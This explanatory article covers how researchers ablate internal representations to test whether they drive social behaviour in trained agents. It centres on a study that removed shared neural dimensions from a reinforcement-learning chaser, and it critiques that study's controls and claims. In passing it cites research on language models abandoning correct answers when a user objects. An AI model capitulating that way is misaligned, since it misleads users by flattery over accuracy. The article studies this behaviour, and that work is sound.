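# Ablating Internal Representations to Test Whether They Drive Social Behaviour in Trained Agents

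## What it means to ablate a representation, and what the test asks

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a neural network's internal activity or weights to measure the effect on behaviour. The method follows lesion studies in neuroscience, where the loss of an ability after damage to a brain region suggests what that region does. Artificial networks allow finer experiments, because a researcher can change a single number inside the network, observe what the system does, then restore the number and run the same situation again.

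A trained agent that chases, coordinates with or gives way to another agent needs information about the other agent, and researchers often find a component inside its network that appears to carry this information. Ablation can test whether the social behaviour depends on that component. The arithmetic is simple, but interpreting a change in behaviour is harder and depends mostly on the comparisons that the experimenter runs alongside the ablation.

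### Activations, directions and policies

A neural network takes in numbers that describe a situation (pixels, positions, words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer's output determines what the system does. Each layer is made up of units that output one number each, and the layer's activation is the vector h of those outputs at one moment. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activation changes with the input. The activation of a layer with 400 units is a point in a 400-dimensional space.

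In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that learns by trial and error to collect reward from its surroundings. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the interaction as a loop: the world changes in response to the agent's last action, the agent receives an observation, the observation updates its memory, and the memory determines the next action. A language model fits the same scheme if we treat the text so far as the observation and the text it produces next as the action.

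A representation is a pattern of activation that carries information about something, such as a partner's position. In the simplest case, one unit would respond to the partner and to nothing else, but such units are uncommon. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, that individual units often respond strongly to several concepts with no obvious connection. Much recent work therefore looks for directions, which are axes in the space of activations. Each direction is in effect a weighted mixture of many units, and several directions together span a subspace.

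### What counts as social behaviour

In these experiments, an action counts as social if it depends on another agent. For example, a pursuer turns when its target turns, a player in a repeated game cooperates after its partner has cooperated, and a chat assistant drops a correct answer because the user objected. The agent doesn't need to feel or understand anything. Observation alone may not reveal whether an action depends on another agent.

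In a small demonstration by Déletang and colleagues, two simulated agents, red and blue, stood in a corridor and stepped left or right at the same moment. One led, choosing its direction at random, and the other matched the leader's step except for a random move 10% of the time. For an observer who only watches, the probability that blue leads stays at 0.5 whatever steps the pair takes. But if the observer forces red to step left and blue steps right, the probability that blue leads rises to 0.823. In causal notation, the forced step is written do(R = left) to distinguish it from seeing red go left.

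The same report shows that an agent can seem to respond to one thing while relying on another. One agent reached a reward pill in a maze in about 99% of runs. During training, the type of floor had always matched the pill's side, and when the analysts placed the pill independently of the floor, the agent found it only about half the time. Similarly, an agent that appears to follow a partner could be following a wall that the partner tends to stay close to. Déletang and colleagues directly changed the surroundings and the agents' movements, and ablation does the same to the activations inside the network.

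### What a probe can establish

Researchers usually find a candidate representation with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read information out of activations. They record the activation in many situations, label each recording with, for example, the partner's position, and fit the probe to predict the label. A linear probe multiplies each unit's output by a weight and adds the results, so its weights define a direction in activation space. If the probe predicts well in situations it was not trained on, a simple calculation can recover the information from the activation.

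Decoding information from a network's internal state with a probe does not show that the rest of the network uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a simple counterexample. Let the correct label Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the network's final internal state equal Z. Let the scores for the two possible answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always below 0, so the model always gives the first answer. A probe on the internal state would be right in every case, yet the answer never varies with Z. Real models show something similar. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probes have recovered the correct answers to questions that a language model answered incorrectly.

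A probe can also succeed by reading a different property from the one it is meant to predict. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category, which can score well on a model that encodes only which word it is processing, because most words belong to a predictable category. Barez and colleagues describe one precaution, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. The difference, called selectivity, guards against a probe flexible enough to fit anything. It protects less against a real correlation, such as the one between a partner's position and the agent's own when the two usually travel together.

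Some researchers have hoped that simple probes would help separate the features a network uses from those that can merely be decoded. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes the view that a linear probe reveals features the network uses, whereas a complex probe risks inferring features it does not use. A simple probe does reduce that risk, but even a very simple one could decode Z in the counterexample. A direct check is to remove the information and measure the effect. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an experiment that removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations and then measured performance on the model's main task. Removing information that could be decoded accurately did not always have a large effect on performance.

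### Choosing a target and removing it

The least selective way to ablate a representation is to hold the outputs of a set of units at zero while the network runs. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) did this to between 5% and 90% of a layer for a whole episode, in agents that controlled simulated carts and pendulums. A unit may take part in several functions, so this method can remove more than the experimenter intended.

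Projection ablation is more selective. It subtracts from the activation its component along a chosen direction d and leaves everything at right angles to d untouched. If d has length 1, the formula is

h' = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, measures how far the activation h extends along d. Multiplying that number by d gives the part of h that lies along d, and subtracting this part from h gives the ablated activation h'. Because h'·d is always zero, a probe that uses d alone can no longer distinguish between situations. To ablate a subspace, the experimenter chooses perpendicular directions of length 1 that span it and subtracts the component of h along each.

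Removing a direction at one layer may not be enough, because later layers can write it back. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction at layer 40 of a language model and projected it out at all 80 layers. An experimenter can instead alter the weights, either by setting selected ones to zero or by changing them so that no layer can write to the direction. A change to the weights applies to every input, whereas an experimenter can ablate activations for a single moment of an episode.

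### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units with activation h = (3, 1), and a probe has found that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) carries information about how near a partner is. Suppose also that the next layer uses the first coordinate as the score for "explore" and the second as the score for "approach", the social action. The component of h along d is h·d = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Ablating d subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from h, which leaves h' = (1.44, −1.08).

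The approach score has fallen from 1 to −1.08, as expected if the direction matters for approaching. But the explore score has also fallen, from 3 to 1.44. This is off-target damage, the loss of functions other than the one the ablation was meant to test. Removing d lowers a score by h·d times the overlap between d and the axis the network uses to compute that score. Here the overlap is 0.8 for approach and 0.6 for explore, so both scores fall. If the overlap is zero, removing d has no direct effect on the score, however well a probe can read d.

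Instead of deleting the component, an experimenter can set it to its average over many situations. If that average is 2.0, the result is (1.44, −1.08) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 0.52). The table also shows the probability of approaching under softmax, a common rule that raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

| Treatment of the component along d | Explore | Approach | Probability of approaching |
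|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact (2.6) | 3 | 1 | 11.9% |
| Removed (0) | 1.44 | −1.08 | 7.4% |
| Set to its average (2.0) | 2.64 | 0.52 | 10.7% |

The direction is the same in all three rows, but one ablation cuts the probability of approaching by more than a third and the other cuts it by a tenth. The choice of replacement value matters so much in real networks partly because the component may never be zero in ordinary operation. An agent that always took the higher-scoring action would explore in every row, so an experimenter who recorded only its choices would see no effect.

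### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, under the conditions tested. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. In the example above, if performance is measured by the probability of approaching, the score is 0.38 for removal and 0.10 for replacement with the average.

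A low score is weak evidence that the network makes no use of the component, because other units may carry the same information or another pathway may take over. Meyes and colleagues found that silencing 30% of the first layer did not affect an agent's ability to balance a pole on a cart, and that some ablations in other tasks increased the reward. They suggest that spare capacity or redundancy may explain the first result, and that competition between units may explain the second.

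A component is sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour under the conditions tested. The usual method is steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction v to the activation h, giving h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues also describe a stricter test, which overwrites everything outside the component with reference values and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A direction can pass the steering test and fail this one, because steering leaves the rest of the network intact and able to act on what was added. Success with steering also doesn't guarantee success with ablation, or vice versa. For example, pushing an activation far along a direction may produce a behaviour that the network normally generates by different means.

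Even a component that passes both tests may carry no social information. For example, a direction might set how fast an agent moves. Removing it would stop the agent from chasing, and strengthening it would make the agent chase harder, but the direction contains nothing about the partner. It therefore does not mediate the partner's influence, which would require that a change in the partner alter the representation and that this alteration change the action.

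To test for mediation, an experimenter can record the component's value while the partner is near and insert it into a run in which the partner is far. If the agent now acts as though the partner were near, the component carries at least part of the influence. Barez and colleagues measure the result as the share of the behavioural difference that the swap recovers. Suppose an agent approaches 20% of the time when its partner is far and 80% when it is near, and the swap raises the 20% to 65%. The swap has recovered 45 of the 60 percentage points, or three quarters. Swapping the speed direction would recover little or nothing, because its value is much the same in both runs.

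### Controls and comparisons

Almost any large enough disturbance will impair a network, so a fall in social behaviour after ablation is weak evidence on its own that the ablated representation drives that behaviour. In a matched control, researchers ablate an unrelated component of similar size to show how much of the effect comes from disturbance in general.

*Arithmetic value representation for hierarchical behavior composition* (Makino, 2022), a study of mice and artificial agents, provides a non-social example. Makino trained reinforcement-learning agents to move an object to the centre of an arena and, separately, to lick a water spout. The agents then learned a task that combined the two. Some units in their networks encoded action values, meaning the future reward to expect from each action in each state. When Makino set the activity of these units to zero, which silenced 11.3% of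 all units for movement and 14.0% for licking, the six agents learned the combined task more slowly (P < 0.001). Silencing half as many value-coding units also slowed them. Silencing as many other units as in the first ablation produced no detectable slowdown (P = 0.83 against no ablation).

The control makes it unlikely that losing a quarter of the units alone explains the result. The result applies only to the artificial agents, since Makino recorded neural activity in the mice but did not ablate any of it. The experiment also measured how fast the agents learned a new task, not how well they performed one they had already learned. And removing the same number of units may not disturb the network equally, because value-coding units might be more active than the others or have stronger connections.

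*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) addresses that last difficulty in steering experiments on language models with three increasingly demanding controls. The first adds a random direction of the same length as the real one. The second derives a direction from the same examples by the same procedure, but with shuffled labels. The third uses random directions adjusted to disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does. The real directions shifted behaviour by an average of 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three controls stayed near zero. Each comparison used only 20 control directions, so the researchers treat their extremes as descriptive and don't claim statistical significance from them.

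A control ablation should also change the model's output in some way, or its failure to change the behaviour under study is uninformative. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction altered the wording of 42 out of 50 responses in one half of the data and 44 out of 50 in the other. The behaviour under study, a kind of derailed response, only fell from 21 cases to 19 in the first half and stayed at 23 in the second. Removing the fitted direction reduced it to 9 cases and 5 cases. The fitted direction therefore accounts for most, though not all, of the behaviour in that model.

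Ablation can also change which questions belong in the comparison. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) examines whether language models give way to a user after answering a question correctly. Removing a direction alters the model's first answer as well as its response to the user, so the researchers compared only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the ablation. They also ablated a direction that had failed their earlier validation. If that had changed behaviour too, they would have had reason to suspect that ablation was disrupting the model in general.

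None of these controls rules out damage to a general ability that social behaviour needs. A non-social comparison task can test for such damage. For a pursuer, the task might be reaching a stationary object in the same arena, which requires the same vision and steering but no tracking of another agent. If the ablated agent still reaches the object but no longer catches its target, loss of movement or sight is a poor explanation. The comparison is less reliable when the tasks differ in difficulty. A moving target is harder to reach than a fixed one, and mild damage of any kind may show up first in the harder task.

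A double dissociation answers this objection. Ablating component A harms behaviour 1 but not behaviour 2, and ablating component B does the reverse. If behaviour 1 were merely more fragile, ablating B should have harmed it too.

Meyes and colleagues report something close to a double dissociation. Damage to the first layer lowered the reward for swinging up a pendulum, while agents that balanced a pole on a cart generally tolerated the loss of up to half of that layer. Damage to the second layer strongly affected the balancing task, but losing up to a third of it only marginally affected the pendulum task. They infer that the first layer represents swinging and the second represents control of the cart. This inference is weaker than a true double dissociation would allow, because they trained a separate network for each task, and the first layer of one network is not the same component as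 the first layer of another.

One way to test an ablation is to replay a fixed history and record only the altered agent's next action. Every input is then identical with and without the ablation, so the immediate effect is easy to isolate. In a closed-loop test, the altered agent's actions shape the later interaction. A small error in pursuit can put the target out of sight, and a single refusal to cooperate can provoke a partner into retaliating for many rounds. The final score then combines the direct effect of the ablation with the partner's reaction to the changed behaviour. Social behaviour consists largely of such exchanges, so a test on a fixed history can miss much of the ablation's effect.

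Live interaction can also hide an effect. In another maze from Déletang and colleagues, a cue at the start showed which way to turn at the end. An agent with no internal memory solved the maze nearly every time, and the analysts suspected it stored the cue in its position by keeping to one side of the corridor. When they pushed it to the opposite side, it reached the correct end in about 11% of runs after one cue and in fewer than 1% after the other. An agent with internal memory still succeeded in 99.6% of runs. Information that guides an action can therefore be stored outside the network, and an agent that has lost its internal record of a partner may work out where the partner is from its own position or its next observation.

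## Removing shared neural dimensions from an agent trained to chase another

Zhang, Phi and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) used projection ablation on a reinforcement-learning agent that had learned to chase another agent. The experiment comes at the end of *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (*Nature*, 2025), which is mostly about mice. The researchers recorded both agents' activations, found directions along which the chaser's activity rose and fell together with its partner's, and removed those directions from the chaser. The chaser then caught its partner less often.

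When two people or animals interact, their brain activity tends to become correlated. It is less clear whether this correlation helps produce the interaction or only reflects each brain following what the other individual does.

### Correlated activity in pairs of mice

The researchers recorded brain activity in pairs of mice that had never met. Each pair spent 10 minutes in a cage with an opaque board between them, then 20 minutes together. Miniature microscopes on the animals' heads filmed neurons in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the front of the brain that helps to regulate social behaviour. A fluorescent protein made the neurons light up when they were active. In 13 pairs the protein was in glutamatergic neurons, which excite other neurons and make up most of the cortex. In 14 pairs it was in GABAergic neurons, which inhibit other neurons.

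The average activity of the two brains was correlated more than expected by chance while the mice interacted, and the correlation was stronger in the GABAergic neurons (P = 0.0023). It dropped when the board separated the animals, and activity in mice from different pairs was not significantly correlated.

Zhang and colleagues then split each animal's neural activity into two parts. The shared subspace contains the directions along which one brain's activity varies with the other's, and the unique subspace contains the rest. The shared subspace accounted for about 30% of the variance (the amount of fluctuation over time) in GABAergic neurons and about 5% in glutamatergic ones.

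Some of the shared activity reflected what the partner was doing. Across 75 tracked features of posture and movement, coordinated behaviour made up only 9% of the behavioural variance, so the mice mostly moved in unrelated ways even while interacting. The partner's uncoordinated movements accounted for 20% of the shared-subspace activity that behaviour could explain, whereas the unique subspace mostly reflected the animal's own behaviour. The shared subspace therefore seemed to hold information about the partner, which matters when interpreting the ablation.

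The study also describes "removing" neurons in mice, which meant deleting their activity from the recordings. When the researchers deleted the 20% of GABAergic neurons that responded most to social behaviour, the remaining activity was less correlated between brains. This helps to locate the correlation, but it can't show how the mice would have behaved without those neurons. To test how removal affects behaviour, the researchers used artificial agents.

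### The chaser and the explorer

The two agents moved up, down, left or right at each step on a board of 10 × 10 tiles. The explorer's main task was to visit new tiles, and the chaser's was to collide with the explorer. Collisions rewarded the chaser and penalised the explorer, and both agents also earned reward for exploring.

Each agent received two lists of 100 numbers, one per tile. The first list had a 1 at the agent's own tile and zeros elsewhere. The second marked the partner's tile in the same way if the partner was inside a 7 × 7 window of vision, and otherwise contained only zeros. These inputs fed a recurrent neural network of 256 units, which had a memory because its activation at each step depended on both the new input and the previous activation. A linear readout turned the 256 outputs into a score for each of the four moves, and these scores set the probabilities of the moves.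 A second readout estimated future reward.

The agents shared no weights. The researchers trained ten pairs from different random starting points with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Each pair trained for 80 million steps (20,000 iterations of 4,000). As training progressed, the chasers collided with the explorers more often and kept them in view longer. The explorers' reward rose steeply at first, then declined as the chasers improved.

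For comparison, the researchers trained other pairs in a non-social environment, where collisions earned nothing extra and the agents could not see each other. These agents learned to explore, but they collided about as often as untrained ones. The environments differ in both reward and input, so a difference in the networks could come from either. The researchers therefore also analysed non-social agents that could see the partner, either through the same 7 × 7 window or across the whole board.

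### How partial least squares correlation finds shared dimensions

Partial least squares correlation (PLSC) was used to find the shared dimensions in both mice and agents. It uses only the two records of activity and no information about behaviour.

The first step is to put the chaser's activity into a matrix X with one row per unit and one column per time step, and the explorer's activity over the same period into a matrix Y. Each row is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a unit does not dominate merely because its output is large. The next step is to compute the cross-covariance matrix

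C = XYᵀ / T

where T is the number of time steps. The entry in row i and column j measures how far unit i of the chaser and unit j of the explorer rise and fall together. For two networks of 256 units, C has 65,536 entries.

A singular value decomposition then rewrites C as a product of three matrices:

C = W_X Δ W_Yᵀ

The first column of W_X is a direction in the chaser's activation space, and the first column of W_Y is a direction in the explorer's. Of all pairs of directions, these two give the largest covariance between the agents. The first diagonal entry of Δ, called a singular value, is that covariance. The second columns give the largest covariance among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on.

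A small invented example shows what the decomposition adds to comparing units one by one. Suppose each network has two units and the rows of the covariance matrix C are (0.24, 0.18) and (0.32, 0.24). The largest covariance between any single pair of units is 0.32. The decomposition gives the direction (0.6, 0.8) for the chaser and (0.8, 0.6) for the explorer, and the covariance along these directions is the first singular value, 0.5. The second singular value is zero, so the networks share only one dimension, which is spread over all four units.

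Real recordings almost never give a singular value of exactly zero, because any two slowly changing signals line up somewhat by chance. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance alignment by shifting one recording in time relative to the other and repeating the analysis for 10,000 random shifts. Shifting preserves the rhythm of each recording but destroys the alignment between them. A dimension counted as shared if its singular value and its correlation both exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the corresponding values from the shifted recordings. The count stopped at the first failure, so if dimensions 1, 2, 3 and 5 passed and dimension 4 did not, the pair had three shared dimensions.

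The researchers described the unique subspace by applying principal component analysis to the activity at right angles to the shared dimensions. This method finds the directions of greatest variance within a single record.

PLSC finds directions with large covariance, whereas the related canonical correlation analysis finds directions with high correlation, even when the signals are faint. The researchers preferred PLSC because it is less sensitive to noise. However, directions with large covariance also tend to have large variance, so ablating them removes much of the network's activity, and some loss of performance would be unsurprising whatever they represent.

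### What the agents shared

Trained social agents had significantly more shared dimensions than non-social agents, and their top shared dimension was more strongly correlated. Non-social agents had almost no shared dimensions even when they could see their partner. Seeing the partner was therefore not enough, and activity became shared only in agents whose reward depended on each other. This result bears on a simple explanation that Scientific American's *Brain Waves Synchronize when People Interact* gives for synchrony in humans, that two brains match because they are seeing or hearing the same thing.

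The researchers also found shared dimensions in three other environments. In one, both agents earned reward by meeting. In another, agents collected coins, and taking the partner's coins hurt the partner. In the third, a more complex game with visual input, a "capturer" hunted a "gatherer" that could retreat to a safe zone. The networks also differed in design, so the correlation isn't specific to one architecture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, look for a similar phenomenon in language models.

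A classifier could decode collisions and the partner's approach or escape from the social agents' activations, but it could not decode the partner's behaviour from the non-social agents' activations. After controlling for the agent's own behaviour, the partner's behaviour explained more of the variance in the top shared dimension than in the network's activity as a whole. The representation of the partner's behaviour was also stronger in chasers than in explorers, as expected if chasing requires closer attention to the partner than exploring does.

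### The ablation and its result

For each pair, the researchers took the chaser's top ten shared dimensions as the columns of a matrix P and replaced the activation h with

h' = (I − PPᵀ)h

where I is the identity matrix. This is the projection ablation described earlier, applied to ten perpendicular directions at once. They computed the chaser's move from h' and let the pair play 100 new episodes of 100 steps. The test was therefore closed-loop, with an intact explorer reacting to an altered chaser.

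Collisions and the share of time the chaser had the explorer in view both fell significantly, and the average distance between the agents rose significantly. The article describes the loss of social behaviour as substantial but shows its size only in the plots. As a control, the researchers removed a comparable amount of variance from other parts of the chaser's activity, which did not significantly reduce social behaviour.

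A single fault in pursuit could produce all three changes, so the measures are not independent evidence. Once the explorer leaves the 7 × 7 window, the chaser no longer receives its position, so it collides less and drifts further away. Even without pursuit, two agents wandering evenly and independently over the board would be within three rows and three columns of each other about 34% of the time, by a calculation that is not in the paper. A fall in viewing time to around that level would therefore be close to a total loss of pursuit.

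The position of the ablation in the network also limits what we can conclude from it. The researchers describe projecting the activation before computing the move scores, and they describe no change to the recurrent update. If the update was unchanged, the network still carried its full activation forward to the next step, and only the readout lost access to the ten dimensions. If W is the 4 × 256 matrix of readout weights, the altered scores are W(I − PPᵀ)h plus a constant, which is exactly what the intact activation h would produce if the readout weights were W(I − PPᵀ). The experiment therefore disconnected the shared dimensions from the chaser's choice of move, but the shared activity could continue inside the recurrent layer, at least while the two agents stayed in contact.

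The formula also sets the ten components to zero, which may be an unusual value for them. The network's units use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a unit's average output is normally above zero. If the researchers applied the formula to the raw outputs, they removed the components' averages along with the fluctuations around them, which could have biased the chaser towards some moves in every situation. Matching a control on variance doesn't correct for this, because variance doesn't depend on the average.

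The most obvious gap is that the measures listed for the ablation don't show whether the altered chaser could still explore. When Zhang and colleagues compared social with non-social agents, they counted the new tiles that chasers visited, but for the ablation they list collisions, time in view and distance. A chaser that bumped into the edge of the board or moved back and forth between two tiles would do badly on all three. Counting new tiles in the same 100 episodes would have shown whether the chaser could still move around the board normally.

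### How much the control rules out

For the "random variance" control, the researchers first removed the ten shared dimensions from the chaser's recorded activity, then shifted each unit's activity by a different amount of time to break up the remaining structure. They ran a principal component analysis on the result and took the top 25 components, which accounted for about as much variance as the ten shared dimensions. They then projected these 25 components out of the chaser's activation and ran another 100 episodes.

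This shows that a chaser can lose a similar amount of activity in other dimensions without a significant loss of social behaviour, so the amount of variance removed is a poor explanation for the result. It does not show how strongly each ablation disturbed the choice of move. That choice depends on only four directions in the 256-dimensional space, one for each row of W, and removing activity orthogonal to all four has no immediate effect on behaviour.

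A calculation, again not from the paper, shows how little of a relevant direction a random ablation may remove. The squared components of any fixed direction of length 1 along 256 perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the axes are randomly oriented, each square averages 1/256, so a random ten-dimensional subspace captures on average 10/256 of the direction's squared length, or 3.9%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. Removing such a subspace would leave the readout about 96% intact, and the agent would probably behave normally even if its behaviour were sensitive to damage in every dimension that mattered.

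The researchers ran a stronger control than this, removing 25 dimensions. The same reasoning gives 25/256, or 9.8%, but that number is only a guide because the 25 components were not randomly oriented. Shifting the units' activity relative to each other in time removes most of the correlation between them, and the principal components of uncorrelated units tend to align with the units that vary most. The overlap with the readout then depends on those units' weights in the readout.

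Two ablations that remove the same variance can have very different effects on a move. Suppose the agent scores a move by projecting its neural activity onto a readout direction w of length 1. A shared direction with a variance of 4 and an overlap of 0.8 with w contributes 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 to the variance of the score. A control direction with the same variance but an overlap of 0.2 contributes 0.2² × 4 = 0.16, one-sixteenth as much.

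The shared dimensions may overlap more with the readout, because the explorer often sees the chaser and its activity therefore reflects where the chaser has just moved. Activity in the chaser that drives its moves will tend to covary with activity in the explorer, and PLSC will tend to select it. Computing ‖WP‖² / ‖W‖² from the trained weights would settle this. The ratio is the share of the readout that lies in the removed subspace, where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If this share were about 10%, the shared dimensions and the control would be about equally well connected to the chaser's moves, and comparing them would be fair. If it were 60%, the control would be of little use.

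A better control would match the disturbance as well as the variance, as *How Far Can You Steer?* did with unrelated prompts. In the chase, the equivalent of unrelated prompts is situations where the explorer is out of view. A researcher could search for control subspaces whose removal changes the chaser's move probabilities in those situations as much as removing the shared dimensions does, then compare how much each removal reduces collisions. If removing the shared dimensions still harmed the chase much more, general damage to movement would be an unlikely cause.

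### Synchrony or partner tracking

If a better control confirmed the result, it would show that the trained chaser uses the ten dimensions to pursue its partner, but not that pursuit depends on synchrony between the two networks. The same dimensions carry information about the partner, and a chaser that can no longer use the explorer's position will stop chasing regardless of what the explorer's network is doing.

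The ablation altered only one agent, while synchrony is a relation between two networks. Removing activity from one network also removes everything else that activity encodes. The researchers used synchrony to find the dimensions, but that doesn't mean the chaser relies on synchrony. Similarly, a company could identify the employees who talk to customers by checking whose phone calls coincide with customers' calls. Sending those employees home would hurt sales because they know the customers, and the timing of the calls was only a way to find them.

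Zhang and colleagues report another result that favours partner tracking. To compare agents against a common opponent, they paired trained chasers with a partner that chose every move at random. Social chasers collided with this partner more than non-social chasers did, kept it in view for longer and stayed closer to it. The chasers couldn't synchronise with the random partner because it had no network that responded to them. Social chasers can therefore outperform non-social ones without synchrony. However, a partner that flees is harder to catch than one that moves at random, so synchrony could still help a chaser catch it.

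Research on bats also suggests how correlated activity can arise from tracking alone. In *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, Zhang, Rose and Yartsev recorded from the frontal cortex of Egyptian fruit bats and modelled the activity of two animals with a linear equation. Each bat's activity decays at a rate C_S and is influenced by its own behaviour and, with strength C_I, by the other bat's activity. The C_I term represents one bat perceiving the other's movements, which affects its brain activity to the extent that it is paying attention.

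In a simplified version of the model, the variance of the two brains' average activity is about (C_S + C_I) / (C_S − C_I) times the variance of their difference. If C_S is 1 and C_I is 0.6, this ratio is 4, and the two brains look strongly synchronised. If the bats are in separate chambers, C_I is zero and the ratio is 1, which matches the recordings, where the two variances were comparable. The model contains no mechanism for synchrony beyond each animal's response to the other. Weakening that response would reduce both the synchrony and the tracking, which is why ablation has such difficulty separating the two.

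The shared dimensions may also contain the chaser's own position. The agents are usually close together during a chase, so activity encoding the chaser's location will covary with activity encoding the explorer's. The inputs give both positions as tiles on the board, and the chaser has to compare them to know which way to turn. An ablation that removed the chaser's position would ruin the pursuit even if it left the explorer's position intact, and it would probably harm exploration too.

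Two tests on the existing agents would separate these explanations. One is to repeat the ablation while the chaser pursues the random partner, and the other is to count the new tiles the altered chaser visits while the explorer is out of view.

| What the ablation removed | Chasing a random partner | Exploring with no partner in view |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrony with the partner's network | Unchanged, as there was no synchrony to lose | Unchanged |
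| Information about the partner's position | Worse | Unchanged |
| The chaser's own position or control of movement | Worse | Worse |

A further test would remove the partner from the input. *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratories, did something similar with mice that had to poke their noses into two ports within 0.75 seconds of each other to receive water. The mice coordinated less well when an opaque divider replaced the transparent one between them. The equivalent for the chaser is to fill the second list of inputs with zeros, which often happened in training. If ablation reduced collisions only to the level of this blinded chaser, loss of partner tracking would explain the whole effect. A larger fall would suggest that ablation had caused additional damage.

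### The paper's claim and the university's

The article's wording is mostly careful. The abstract refers to disrupting the neural components that contribute to shared neural dynamics, which describes the experiment accurately and does not claim that the sharing itself caused the social behaviour. In places the article goes further, concluding that these components have a crucial role in the "emergence" of social interaction, although the researchers ablated chasers that had already finished training. To test whether the components matter for the emergence of chasing, they would have had to suppress them while the agents were learning. The abstract also says that the findings highlight the significance of shared neural dynamics "in driving social interactions", which is a claim about the sharing rather than the components.

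According to UCLA Health's press release, *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*, the ablation provided direct evidence that "synchronized neural patterns causally drive social interactions". The claim isn't limited to artificial agents, although the researchers removed nothing from the brains of the mice. It also presents synchrony as the cause, when the experiment only shows that the chaser's moves depended on activity that happened to be synchronised. The evidence supports the narrower claim that trained chasers choose their moves using dimensions that covary with their partner's activity, and that they chase less well when the readout can no longer use those dimensions.

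### Synchronous stimulation in mice

An experimenter can also add synchrony and watch for a change in behaviour, as Yang, Wu, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues did in *Wireless multilateral devices for optogenetic studies of individual and social behaviors* (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2021). They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a researcher can switch them on or off. Light normally reaches the brain through an optical fibre, which tethers the animal and reduced how far the mice in this study moved. The new devices sit under the skin and draw power from an antenna around the cage, and an experimenter can change each animal's stimulation separately while the group interacts. McCarty (2021), in *Wireless optogenetic devices sync neurons among mice*, reports that the developers expect to be able to control neurons in 256 animals at once.

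Yang and colleagues report that inducing synchrony in the medial prefrontal cortex changed how mice interacted within a group. This tests sufficiency, whereas the ablation of the chaser tested necessity. Its advantage over the ablation is that better tracking of the partner can't be the direct cause of the change, because the light pulses come from outside and contain no information about what the other mouse is doing.

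The main alternative explanation is that stimulation alters social behaviour whether or not the animals receive it in step. In *Colocalized, bidirectional optogenetic modulations in freely behaving mice*, two mice received synchronised light in the ventral tegmental area, a region rich in neurons that release dopamine. Red light, which excited the neurons, strongly increased sniffing and attacking compared with rest, and blue light, which inhibited them, suppressed both behaviours. Mice without the light-sensitive proteins showed no significant effect, so the light itself was not responsible. But exciting dopamine neurons could make each mouse more sociable even without synchrony, and a comparison with rest can't separate the two effects. Separating them requires a comparison in which both animals receive the same number of pulses but at different times from each other. The devices of Yang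 and colleagues allow this because they can drive some animals in a group in step and others out of step.

The chaser and explorer would allow a cleaner version of the same experiment. A researcher could add one random signal to the shared dimensions of both agents, and in other episodes add two independent signals of the same strength. Each agent would be disturbed equally in both conditions, and only the relation between the two networks would differ. If the agents interacted more when given the common signal, synchrony itself would be affecting their behaviour. The researcher would first have to check that the common signal wasn't simply pushing both agents in the same direction, which would keep them close together without any chasing.

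## Partner information found inside agents, and how far its use was tested

The UCLA researchers removed the shared dimensions while the chaser was playing. Three other studies found information about a partner inside trained networks, but none altered a network during an interaction. Those researchers instead changed the agents' training, scrambled recorded activations or compared networks with one another. These methods support different causal claims.

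### Partners' abilities in a cooking game

Overcooked-AI is a simulated kitchen in which two agents make soup together and share a single reward. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether an agent would learn to represent its partner's abilities without being trained to. They trained a recurrent network of 128 units with PPO, mainly rewarding it for soup delivered. Its partners had two jobs, preparing ingredients and serving soup, and differed in how often they could act on each. The agent was not told these speeds, but it had an extra action that set which job the partner worked on, so it could earn more reward by working out what each partner was good at.

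With unfamiliar partners, the trained agent earned more reward than a network without memory or a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It also tended to put partners on the job they did faster. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode for one with the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered, and the agent moved the new partner to the other job.

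The researchers trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's network activation, averaged from the start of an episode up to a given moment. The recordings covered 46 partners in each of five kitchens, with 20 episodes per partner. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the agent spent more time with the partner, but the paper shows it only as curves.

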